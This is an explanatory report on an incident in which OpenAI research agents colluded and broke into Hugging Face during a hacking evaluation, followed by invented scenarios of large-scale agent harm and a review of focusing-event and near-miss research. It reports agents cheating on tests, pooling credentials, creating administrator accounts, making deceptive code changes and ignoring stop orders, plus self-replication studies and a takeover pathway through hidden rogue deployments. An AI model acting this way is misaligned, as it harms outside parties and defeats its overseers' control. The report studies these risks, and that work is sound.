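The METR and Redwood investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, concentrating on the events of 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the earlier behaviour in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. It also excluded some of the most important questions, including how the agents came to behave this way and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the main research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

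The investigators also had far too much to read, with some transcripts running to many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to side with the agents they were reading about. One described a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators say they cannot rule out that the model deliberately misled them, though they saw no specific case of it.

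OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning and cut details about how it had trained the main model. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 of free computing for the analysis. The investigators say they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

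Some readers concluded that the investigation was not independent in any normal sense. The investigators' access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill, and one critic called for investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes. Others complained that three people working for six days were nowhere near enough. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues do outline the prompt, in which OpenAI told the agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other method would fail.

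The investigators' account of that one week is probably sound. They say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. After their second visit they reported that they seemed to have only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied far more transcripts. They estimate that the final set covered just over 90% of the activity on the board that week. On the last visit they also discovered the interference with records, which reflected badly on OpenAI. Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, partly from its own logs, so the basic story of the break-in does not depend on OpenAI's word. But the public has mostly OpenAI's version of the weeks before and after.

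### Halfway to a takeover, or trying hard to pass a test?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion than the joint report. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra compared the attack with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, which typically involved a single agent editing a test or looking up an answer. The attack felt to Cotra like more than half of the distance from that cheating to a full AI takeover.

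Cotra's scenario begins inside an AI company. Agents first set up a rogue deployment, meaning copies of a model that keep running on the company's computers without the company's knowledge. They interfere with the systems that might detect them and draw newer, more capable models into the group. As the company hands more of its work to AI, the group gradually gains control of the company and of the models it builds next. By then governments and armed forces may depend on those models too, which could let the group seize power by force. Cotra expects agents to be able to establish a lasting, hidden rogue deployment by about the end of February 2027, but gives no dates for the later steps. Cotra also fears that the Hugging Face attack may be the last clear warning, because future agents could hide their tracks better and companies could cover up what they find.

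Others think the agents were only trying very hard to pass a test. OpenAI said soon after the attack that its models had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology also found no broader goal. Much of the evidence fits this view. One important organiser of the cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the searches it had ordered found no link to the test. Agents that lost their access on 13 July mostly waited or reported the fault to the board. The conditions were also unusual. The agents were taking a hacking test with many impossible tasks, and they had huge budgets and reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

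This reading doesn't easily explain why some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the others. Some believed they had already failed and had nothing to lose. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But others shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some wrote about making the "collective" more capable in general. OpenAI says some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

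Cotra's "more than half" is an impression rather than a measurement, and some of the remaining steps are hard. A hidden deployment would have to deceive people for months. These agents focused on an automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to avoid human detection. Once OpenAI's staff understood what was happening, they stopped the tests, deleted the 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and had shut down the main model by 25 July.

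The first step looks more plausible. Agents used improvised message boards inside OpenAI for almost eight weeks, from mid-May to early July, before anyone wiped one, and that was an accident. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system. They were apparently still just working on the test. An agent can leave a way in for a later model without wanting power.

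## How agents could cause large-scale harm: five scenarios

An agent might do far more damage than the ones that attacked Hugging Face if it had a different task or if more firms depended on it. The five scenarios below are invented. Losses above $1 billion are easiest to imagine when one fault hits thousands of firms at once. More than 50 deaths or serious injuries would most likely come from an agent that disrupts a hospital or a utility.

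### An agent wipes a shared provider

Suppose a company runs payroll and scheduling software for 10,000 small firms and stores all their records. It gives a maintenance agent an administrator's key and asks it to cut the storage bill. The agent deletes what looks like an abandoned test copy of the database but is actually the live version. The standby copies, which mirror the live database, delete their records too. The same key opens the backups, and the agent removes those as well because they cost money to keep.

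By morning the firms can't see who is on shift or what they owe their staff. Most lose a few days of trade. Firms that kept no backup of their own suffer most, along with employees who are paid late. The provider may go bankrupt, leaving its customers little to recover.

Any one of several simple precautions would stop this sequence of events. The provider could keep its backups under a different key, delay every deletion by a few days, or let the agent list files but not remove them. Security engineers call the last of these least privilege, and it is the first of ten principles for managing agents in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026).

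PocketOS experienced a small version of this scenario, but agents can also reach much larger stores of data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that exploited a flaw in Lilli, an internal AI platform with more than 40,000 users at the consulting firm McKinsey. Within two hours the agent could read and alter the platform's database. Although this was a deliberate break-in, it gave the agent the kind of access it would need to delete data carelessly. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at the London insurance market, asked its members about downtime caused by a malfunctioning AI. Those who answered agreed that there was already at least some risk of it.

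Such a disaster is less likely at the biggest cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on, so wiping a region at one of them would be very costly, but Trout and colleagues say the major cloud companies have a proven record of resilience. A mid-sized provider is a more plausible victim because it can have thousands of customers and still keep one key that gives access to everything.

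### The same mistake in thousands of firms

Suppose 10,000 firms use the same agent to pay their suppliers, and its developer moves it to a newer model overnight. The new model misreads credit notes (records of money a supplier owes the firm) as bills, so every copy of the agent starts paying them. This is a correlated failure, in which the same fault appears in many places at once because they run the same model or software. The harm doesn't need to spread from one firm to another.

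Honest suppliers return the money, but some firms run short of cash before it arrives and miss their own payments. Once somebody notices, the developer can stop the harm by going back to the old model. It could have tried the new model on 1% of customers first, and each firm could have capped the agent's daily payments.

A simple formula gives the size of the loss:

loss = firms using the agent × share harmed × average loss

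If 10,000 firms use the agent and 5% of them lose $200,000 each, those 500 firms lose $100 million in total, a tenth of the large-scale threshold. These are illustrative round numbers, not estimates.

| Assumptions | Firms | Share harmed | Average loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10,000 | 5% | $200,000 | $100 million |
| Ten times the firms | 100,000 | 5% | $200,000 | $1 billion |
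| Ten times the share | 10,000 | 50% | $200,000 | $1 billion |
| Ten times the average loss | 10,000 | 5% | $2 million | $1 billion |
| Ten times the firms and the share | 100,000 | 50% | $200,000 | $10 billion |
| Ten times all three | 100,000 | 50% | $2 million | $100 billion |

The number of firms affected is the figure that could most easily grow tenfold. Trout and colleagues report that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A fault in one of their models, rather than in one developer's agent, could therefore affect well over 100,000 firms.

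The share of customers harmed could reach 50% in an outage, which affects everybody at once. It is less likely to get that high when the agent keeps working but makes expensive mistakes, because a fault affecting half of all customers is obvious and somebody will usually stop it before each customer loses much. A fault affecting one customer in twenty can run for longer, so the share harmed and the average loss will seldom both be very high.

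An average loss of $2 million is plausible if the customers are large. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software. Surveys are less helpful. AllMind, a news aggregator, cites an EY survey in which 99% of 975 businesses reported financial losses related to AI, two-thirds of them above $1 million. But Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that only one in five insurance professionals surveyed by the insurance broker Gallagher in 2026 said their clients had already had such losses. The two surveys asked different people, and neither separates accidents caused by agents from other AI losses.

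The formula also does not show how the losses are distributed. Suppose each of the 10,000 firms has a 5% chance of losing $200,000 in any year. The average annual loss is $100 million whether the firms fail independently or all together. If they fail independently, about 500 firms lose money at different times each year, the total stays close to $100 million, and no single incident comes near the threshold. If they all fail together, they lose nothing in nineteen years out of twenty and $2 billion at once in the other year.

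### How closely models fail together

Experiments suggest that copies of one model behave much more like the second case. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested groups of ten agents on forecasting questions. When all ten ran on the same model, the correlation between their errors was about 0.68, which made them equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. For agents on different models, the correlation was about 0.40, and ten of them were equivalent to 2.2. The formula for this equivalent number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation.

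Mixing models therefore helps, but not very much. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which models from different companies chose the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies made more similar errors than two weak models from the same company. If that pattern holds elsewhere, correlated failure will get worse as models improve, and buying from a second supplier will not eliminate it.

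Programs written by agents can share faults too. In a 1980s experiment, Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who used five coding agents, running on 23 models in total, to write 48 versions of the original program. These versions also shared substantial failures. A firm that asks a second agent to check the first one's payments should expect less protection than it would get from an unrelated checker.

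Forecasting questions and simulated markets are quite different from unpaid invoices, and *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* leaves open whether its result applies outside finance. Trout and colleagues also give two reasons why a fault at one company might not affect everyone. Each company offers several families of models that fail in different ways, and most developers of AI applications keep a rival's model on standby. A standby is very useful in an outage, but it does little about a wrong payment that looks normal, because nobody knows to switch.

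A single change to an AI model has already reached very large numbers of people. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because the model was flattering users and sometimes reinforcing their delusions. Trout and colleagues also mention a flaw that could have leaked customer records from every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform.

A model can also become unavailable without warning. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a study by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum for the risk-modelling firm CyberCube, describes how Anthropic's Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026 and came off the market three days later under pressure from the US government. It returned on 1 July. Few firms could have come to depend on it in three days, but many more would suffer if an established model were withdrawn as suddenly.

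None of these events caused a known loss close to $1 billion. The best evidence that a shared fault can cost that much comes from ordinary software. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the 2024 CrowdStrike outage cost the United States tens of billions of dollars.

### An attack on a hospital as a step in a task

A health-research company asks an agent for current waiting times at every hospital in a region. One hospital doesn't publish them. The agent finds a working login, enters the hospital's network and runs so many searches that the patient-records system crashes. Staff go back to paper records, postpone operations and send ambulances elsewhere.

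One hospital could probably cope for a day without its records system. The danger grows if the agent crashes the servers of a supplier that runs the system for forty hospitals. Some patients would then get late treatment or a wrong dose, and fifty could die or suffer serious injury even if the financial damage stayed far below $1 billion. An attack on a power company during a heatwave could have a similar effect, while an attack on a payment firm would mostly cause shops to lose sales.

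The research company could prevent all this by limiting which sites its agent can reach. The hospital has no say in that, since it never agreed to deal with the agent. It has to rely on its own defences, such as a second proof of identity at login, a records system closed off from the public internet and staff who have practised working on paper.

The attack on Hugging Face is the strongest evidence that an agent would break into an outsider's systems to finish a task. METR also found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks", as quoted in the 80,000 Hours podcast transcript *Landmark new METR report*. Newer models are not reliably better behaved. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published results on supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install. In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra engaged in these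 attacks without permission more often than the company's earlier models did.

Criminals and spies have already shown that agents can carry out serious attacks. In *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, Lee (2026) describes an attacker who used Anthropic and OpenAI tools against nine Mexican government agencies and compromised some 400 million records. The attacker set the tasks and left the tools to work out the steps. A Chinese-speaking group used teams of agents against about 50 organisations, including some that run critical infrastructure. In July 2026, according to Laux and colleagues, an agent carried out an entire ransomware attack, from the break-in to the ransom demand, and encrypted a live database. All three cases were misuse, so they are evidence of what agents can do, but not of what they would do unprompted.

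As at Hugging Face, the agent is only looking for information, so deliberate sabotage is unlikely. An accidental crash is more plausible. In early July 2026, traffic from OpenAI's agents knocked out one of the company's internal services, apparently by accident. A crash would still have to last a long time or affect many hospitals to kill 50 people.

Governments are preparing mainly for deliberate attacks. In October 2026, the finance ministers of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, agreed to rehearse AI attacks on banks (Sellers, 2026, *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*). The rehearsal would also help banks prepare for a rogue agent, because they would have to restore the same systems whether an attacker or a rogue agent took them down.

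### Personal agents with money and messages

A man connects a personal agent to his email, bank card, insurer and pharmacy, and asks it to cut the household's spending. The agent cancels a streaming service, as he wanted. It also cancels a repeat prescription he seems not to need and a home-insurance policy that looks like a duplicate, and he doesn't learn that the policy was cancelled until after a fire.

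Other users of the same agent mostly lose small sums, such as a cancellation fee or a deposit, and many never trace the loss to the agent. Like the overpaid household bills, this harm is spread across many people. A few users lose a home or end up in hospital, but their cases may look like unrelated personal misfortunes.

The number of people exposed is growing quickly. In October 2026, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its personal agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to the broadcaster CNA. In early December, OpenAI opened its rival agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, Fortune reported. Earlier in the year, Moltbook, the social network for agents, registered 2.6 million of them within weeks of its launch, according to *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies of agents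 in an isolated test environment. Registrations overstate use because people can sign up and never return, and one person can register many agents.

With 10 million users, the total loss passes $1 billion only if losses average more than $100 across all users, which is a lot for one fault. If 1% of users lost $50 each, the total would be $5 million. A much lower failure rate could reach the threshold for serious injuries. If one user in 100,000 went without an essential medicine and was badly hurt, there would be 100 victims, twice the threshold. They would count as a single incident only if the same fault caused all the injuries.

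The closest recorded event happened to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta and was unusually well placed to deal with it. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) reports that Yue had told an agent not to act without approval, but it began deleting Yue's emails in bulk and ignored repeated orders to stop. Yue had to cut it off by other means. Somebody who was asleep, or who didn't know how to shut the agent down, would have lost more. Krueger, who campaigns for a global halt to advanced AI development, treats the episode as part of a pattern, but it is worrying even on its own.

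A rule that the agent must ask before spending money or cancelling anything would prevent most of this harm if the software enforced it, rather than relying on a text instruction as Yue did. But users may tire of the questions and approve everything. Fortune (2026) describes a proposal called ARS, which borrows from finance. A vault would hold the fee until the agent had delivered the work, companies would post collateral before their agents could touch a customer's funds, and an underwriter could promise to reimburse losses. This would work well for a botched currency trade but would help much less with a cancelled prescription, because repaying the money does not undo the injury.

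### Agents that pay their own way

In the fifth scenario, a trader gives an agent a cryptocurrency wallet, rents it a server and tells it to keep itself running on what it earns. The trader then dies. When the money runs low, the agent breaks into a stranger's computer and copies itself there to save rent. The copies do the same, so no single company can switch them all off. The owners of those computers pay the electricity bills, and more people lose money if the agents turn to fraud.

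*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) lists four requirements for this: the agent must work without a person, get and spend money, move or copy itself between computers, and adapt when conditions change. The idea got much of its early attention from METR's 2024 work on rogue replication. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws on that work to argue that shutting down individual servers would be useless against agents that can reliably copy themselves.

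Researchers have since measured several of the necessary skills. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks from UK AISI, covers getting resources, stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), copying the model onto new computers and staying there. In 2025 the five models it tested could rent computers and write self-spreading programs, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and cloud companies use and to keep a copy running. Success rates on tests of this kind rose from under 5% in 2023 to more than 60% by mid-2025, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. In later UK AISI results, the best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but still worse at copying themselves and keeping access.

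AI models have quickly become better at copying themselves since then. In May 2026 the research group Palisade reported that models could break into a computer, install a working copy of themselves and use that copy to attack the next machine. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* gives the success rate as 81%, up from 6% a year earlier. One freely downloadable model spread from the United States to Canada, Finland and India, taking about 50 minutes each time. A court order in one country wouldn't remove the copies in the others.

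But Palisade had given the target computers known types of vulnerabilities and told the models to spread. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought the work pointed to better hacking tools more than to an AI escaping. As of January 2026, the UK institute had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

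Agents seem to find it harder to earn their running costs than to copy themselves. In August 2026 a hobbyist in Poland gave an agent a server and $21.50 in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and told it to pay for itself. After a month it had made $1.11, according to Manifund's *Can an AI agent pay for itself?* The server cost about $10 a day, so the agent had covered less than half of one percent of its rent. A second copy on a rented server would have doubled the loss. This was only one agent, and others may do better, but the result suggests that an agent without an owner would have to steal computing power or money to keep running. Krueger mentions a Chinese agent that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency in March 2026, but does not explain why it did so.

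Some agents are already designed to pay for their own operation from what they earn. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, launched in 2024, where agents hold their own wallets, issue digital tokens to raise money and create successors. Special hardware seals their passwords so that even the person who launched them cannot take over. Some of the agents, however, have died out under market pressure. Agents with wallets also still depend on the machines they run on, and as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, an administrator can shut down the server.

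This is the least plausible of the five routes to large-scale harm in the near term. The agents would need to pass identity checks, buy or steal computing power for months, and evade the people trying to remove them. Their presence alone would mostly run up other people's bills, so to cause a disaster they would probably also have to do something like the hospital attack. A hidden group of agents inside an AI company, as in Ajeya Cotra's account, would not need to buy or steal computing power because the company would be paying for it.

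### What insurers and forecasters expect

The largest published figure comes from Trout and colleagues, who consider a catastrophe that causes about $100 billion in direct damage. It could also erase several trillion dollars of economic output, because frightened firms would stop using AI and insurers would withdraw cover. Reaching $100 billion with the formula above requires all three factors to grow tenfold. Rosanes calls the figure a risk scenario rather than a forecast. It comes from a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies and insures agents, and some people in the industry have pointed out that the company benefits from demand for specialist cover. The report's co-authors include researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and several universities, which makes it more than marketing, although the $100 billion figure still isn't a measurement.

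Other insurers have mostly listed scenarios without pricing them. Those in Lloyd's Market Association (2026) include systemic failure of automated vehicles and failure of AI-driven safety systems, for example in power generation. The association's underwriters expect the heaviest impact in professional indemnity, which covers bad advice and poor service, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Professional indemnity faces biggest impact from AI loss event, say underwriters* (2026). Their main worry is therefore closer to AI tools giving clients wrong answers than to attacks by agents.

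CyberCube's study sorts possible losses into six families but doesn't estimate the size of any. Laux and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the limits of outside scans, which can show that a company uses Anthropic's Claude but not what it uses Claude for or what the agent is allowed to access. An insurer can therefore estimate the number of firms in the formula much more accurately than the share harmed or the average loss.

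Baiju Devani of Armilla AI, another company in the AI insurance business, is confident that a large shared failure will happen eventually, according to Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*. The same article cites a study for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system and does not sell insurance. The study warns that reliance on a few AI companies creates single points of failure.

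### Why the losses might stay small

Sceptics can point out that every scenario needs several protections to fail in a row. A provider with separate backups loses a day of work but stays in business. Permission limits can stop an agent from paying out large sums, and a company that expects to be sued over any harm has a reason to restrict its agents beforehand. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60% of business leaders said fear of errors and malfunctions had already led them to slow their adoption of AI.

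The record so far supports the sceptics. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could in principle disable agents everywhere, but by mid-2026 none had lasted or caused a major loss. Developers rebuild much of the software every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to do harm than it would in a machine that stays in service for decades. Trout and colleagues also estimate that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use multiplied by about 4.5 each year. Those rates imply that incidents per use fell by about 80% over the two years. Trout and colleagues caution that the data are noisy and cover very different events, including misuse.

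The worst errors can become more harmful even as errors become rarer. A bank that replaces a thousand careless clerks with one careful agent will have fewer errors, but any error can now occur in every branch. Trout and colleagues think the largest losses from single incidents are growing as firms give AI more consequential work. Only one business in five reported having a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

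The argument for relying on several protections also assumes that they fail independently. If a backup, a deletion delay and a human check each fail independently once in a hundred times, all three fail together once in a million times. But if one administrator's key can switch off all three, they fail together once in a hundred times. PocketOS lost its backups along with its live data in much the same way.

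The sceptics are probably right about the typical accident, in which one firm will lose some time and money. Their case is weaker for shared models, because even a second supplier doesn't give a company much independence. It is also weaker for hospitals, because restoring a records system from a backup does not help a patient who received the wrong dose while the system was down.

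## What turns an accident into a trigger for new rules

If an AI agent crashed a records system and fifty hospital patients died, legislators would certainly discuss it, but they might not pass a law. Many disasters get a burst of attention without leading to new laws, while some accidents that killed nobody have led to major changes. Political scientists and psychologists have studied why, and the size of the damage explains only part of the difference.

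### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book about how issues reach the US government's agenda. Kingdon thought that people in government often don't notice a problem from statistics alone, and that a crisis or disaster can get their attention. Thomas Birkland made the idea more precise in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

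Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals possible future harm. The harm is, or could be, concentrated on one place or one group of people, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) applies this definition to COVID-19 and concludes that the pandemic doesn't fit, because it unfolded slowly, struck everywhere and did not surprise experts. An AI incident that killed nobody could fit, because the definition includes events that only reveal possible future harm.

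Such an event can open a policy window, a short period in which a law that had no chance a month earlier can pass. Kingdon described policymaking as three mostly separate streams. The problem stream contains the problems competing for attention, such as a hospital system that an agent has crashed. The policy stream contains proposed solutions, such as a draft law limiting which sites an agent may reach. The politics stream contains the public mood, the interest groups and the party in power. The window opens when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide.

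Supporters and opponents of a new rule both know that the opportunity to pass it after an accident won't last. According to Birkland's *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), supporters rush to present the event as proof that current policy has failed, while opponents try to slow things down until the alarm fades and people start asking what the rule would cost. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field, which is a much weaker effect than changing the law. DeLeo and colleagues point out that school shootings in the United States regularly take over the agenda but seldom lead to new policy.

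DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that policy windows tend to open as experience of a problem builds up, rather than after one-off events. If that holds for AI, the deleted databases and the spam on other people's websites may have made the attack on Hugging Face more influential than it would have been alone. Many laws passed after disasters just give more money to existing programmes, so a new law doesn't prove that a government has learned anything.

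### Disasters, near misses and warning shots

Suppose an agent searching for waiting times overloads a hospital's records system. This is a disaster if sixty patients die, and a near miss if the system stays up only because a technician happened to be restarting a server. A laboratory demonstration puts no patients at risk, because researchers show that an agent can crash a copy of the system.

The near miss and an accident that killed two patients could also be warning shots, meaning signs of greater danger to come. The demonstration could be one in principle, but it is easy to dismiss because the researchers arranged it. When Palisade showed AI models copying themselves from computer to computer, sceptics could answer that Palisade had told them to. Birkland's definition of focusing events excludes anything that people in the debate planned in advance, such as a protest rally, and a staged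 demonstration is also planned in advance. The attack on Hugging Face began as a laboratory test but ended on another company's servers, so OpenAI couldn't describe it as only an experiment.

"Warning shot" is an awkward term because whether an incident counts as one depends on what people conclude from it. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* includes the objection that one person's warning shot is another's "easily patched minor bug", since by definition nothing terrible happened that time. Someone who promises to take a risk seriously after a warning shot can therefore always decide that the latest incident was not one. Definitions also vary widely in strictness. Under one used in debates among AI safety researchers, an event counts only if it changes the minds of more than half of the relevant sceptics. COVID-19 probably wouldn't count as a warning shot for worse pandemics under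 that definition.

### Why a small accident can alarm people more than a large one

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in the journal Science in 1987 that an accident's effect on society depends heavily on its signal value, meaning what it suggests about future danger. A train crash can kill many people and cause little alarm, because people understand trains and expect an occasional crash. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause enormous alarm if people take it as a sign of worse to come. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time but did lasting damage to the American nuclear industry.

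Slovic's surveys found that people judge hazards mainly by two qualities, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is highest when a hazard seems uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, and unfamiliarity is highest when it is new, hard to observe and poorly understood. People take an accident as the strongest warning of further harm when the technology involved is both dreaded and unfamiliar.

This helps explain why the attack on Hugging Face worried people more than its damage seemed to justify. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 cost far more, but faulty updates are familiar, and people could assume the company would test the next one better. They had never seen hundreds of agents organise themselves to break into another company.

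An accident's signal value falls as similar accidents repeat. The first report of an agent deleting a live database suggested something new about agents, but by the tenth, the main lesson is mostly that firms should keep better backups. Slovic's research is also about how people perceive risk, and public fear doesn't always lead to a law.

### How near misses reassure people

Experiments suggest that people often find a near miss reassuring, when it should serve as a warning because it reveals a danger without harming anyone.

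Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision-making at Georgetown University, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager for *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). The manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss in which luck prevented failure, or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as well after the near miss as after the success, and significantly differently after the failure.

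In a second set of experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. In one of these experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data about failures, but gave only one group a paragraph about near misses. People who had the near-miss information made riskier choices.

Surviving a danger is evidence that the danger is small, but usually weak evidence. Suppose a security manager thinks the chance that an intruder with administrator access causes a serious outage is either 10% or 1%, and considers the two equally likely. After one harmless intrusion, the manager should lower the probability of the 10% figure from 50% to about 48%. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether this kind of updating explained their results. They found that participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, so repeating the probability to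 them would not have helped much.

The same thing happens with natural disasters. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) compared people who had and had not experienced a near miss. Those who had narrowly escaped flood damage chose less insurance, and some chose none. Those who had escaped an earlier hurricane by chance were less willing to evacuate. Specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters behaved the same way, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011).

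How people interpret a near miss affects how cautious they are afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested people on hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more likely to take precautions. A reader of Schneier's blog post about this research, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), recalled the space shuttle Challenger. Hot gas had partly burned through rubber seals on earlier flights, and some at NASA treated the design as safe because the gas had not burned all the way through.

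*Close encounters* (Dillon) calls a comforting near miss "resilient" and an alarming one "vulnerable". Visible damage is part of what makes a near miss alarming. In an experiment reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people facing a hurricane took fewer precautions if they had heard about an earlier near miss that did no harm. Those who had heard about a near miss with obvious bad effects did not cut back on precautions. The harmless near miss had made people more optimistic in general.

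The attack on Hugging Face can be seen as a success for the defenders or as a warning. The company locked the intruders out and the damage was small, but luck played a large part. OpenAI called the attack a warning shot. A legislator who hears only that the damage was small may conclude that the defences worked.

AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals, calls the research "unequivocal" that people find near misses more reassuring than alarming. That fairly summarises the experiments, but real behaviour is more mixed. Dillon cites a study of South Carolina in 1996, when many people evacuated before Hurricane Bertha missed the state. The false alarm had little influence on their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

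Organisations can also learn to take near misses seriously. Airlines learn from them, though not as well as they could (Claims Journal, *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed*, 2015). A study of two decades of unmanned NASA flights found that staff reported more near misses when the agency put safety ahead of other goals (BYU News, *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, 2014). OpenAI's response to the June message board suggests that AI companies have much less practice at this.

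### Eight conditions for a warning shot that works

A 2026 essay tries to combine these ideas into a checklist of eight conditions for AI. Its writers want an immediate halt to developing more powerful general AI, and they ask whether any warning shot would persuade governments to act.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible, given what people know now |
| Timely | It comes while there is still time to prevent something worse |
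| Visceral | It makes a strong impression |
| Sudden | The event or its effects arrive quickly, so that people experience a definite moment |
| Unexpected | It falls well outside what the audience thought plausible |
| Attributed to AI | People believe AI caused it, whether or not it did |
| Backlash | It makes people want to restrain AI rather than build more of it |
| Ready response | A well-formed policy exists, with advocates in a position to push it |

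The first seven conditions describe the event and its effects on people. The eighth resembles Kingdon's policy stream, and the essay does not grade it because it depends little on which event occurs. Campaigners can also do more about it in advance than about the other seven. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that a concrete incident could open discussion of rules that currently look politically impossible, such as mandatory oversight.

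According to the essay, a pandemic that someone created with AI's help would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but people probably wouldn't blame AI. Scientists still haven't settled where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with AI might look no different from a natural one. The AI company might have deleted the incriminating conversations or prefer to hide them, and a careful attacker would spread the work over several accounts and models. Governments would also want AI to help develop treatments, so a backlash is doubtful. *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that AI companies would respond to such an attack by asking to build a better AI for defence.

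Military uses of AI are less likely to trigger new rules. AI has entered command systems gradually and mostly in secret since 2017, and some 80,000 US personnel now use the Pentagon's Maven system, so there may never be a single moment of shock. Commanders also have little reason to object, because AI lets them choose targets many times faster. Film of armed robots confronting a crowd would shock viewers, but they might blame the police or the manufacturer. In Ukraine, robots are popular because they take risks that soldiers would otherwise take. If AI wrote software that let one drone beat ten ordinary ones, most armies would want to buy it.

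A cyberattack on critical infrastructure easily has a visceral impact on the public. When criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's billing systems in 2021, American drivers queued for petrol, even though the attackers never reached the pipeline's controls. Hackers who cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015 made much less of an impression outside the security field because the outage lasted only hours. Investigators could probably often trace an attack to AI, but people may get used to such attacks, and the most likely response is to buy more AI for defence.

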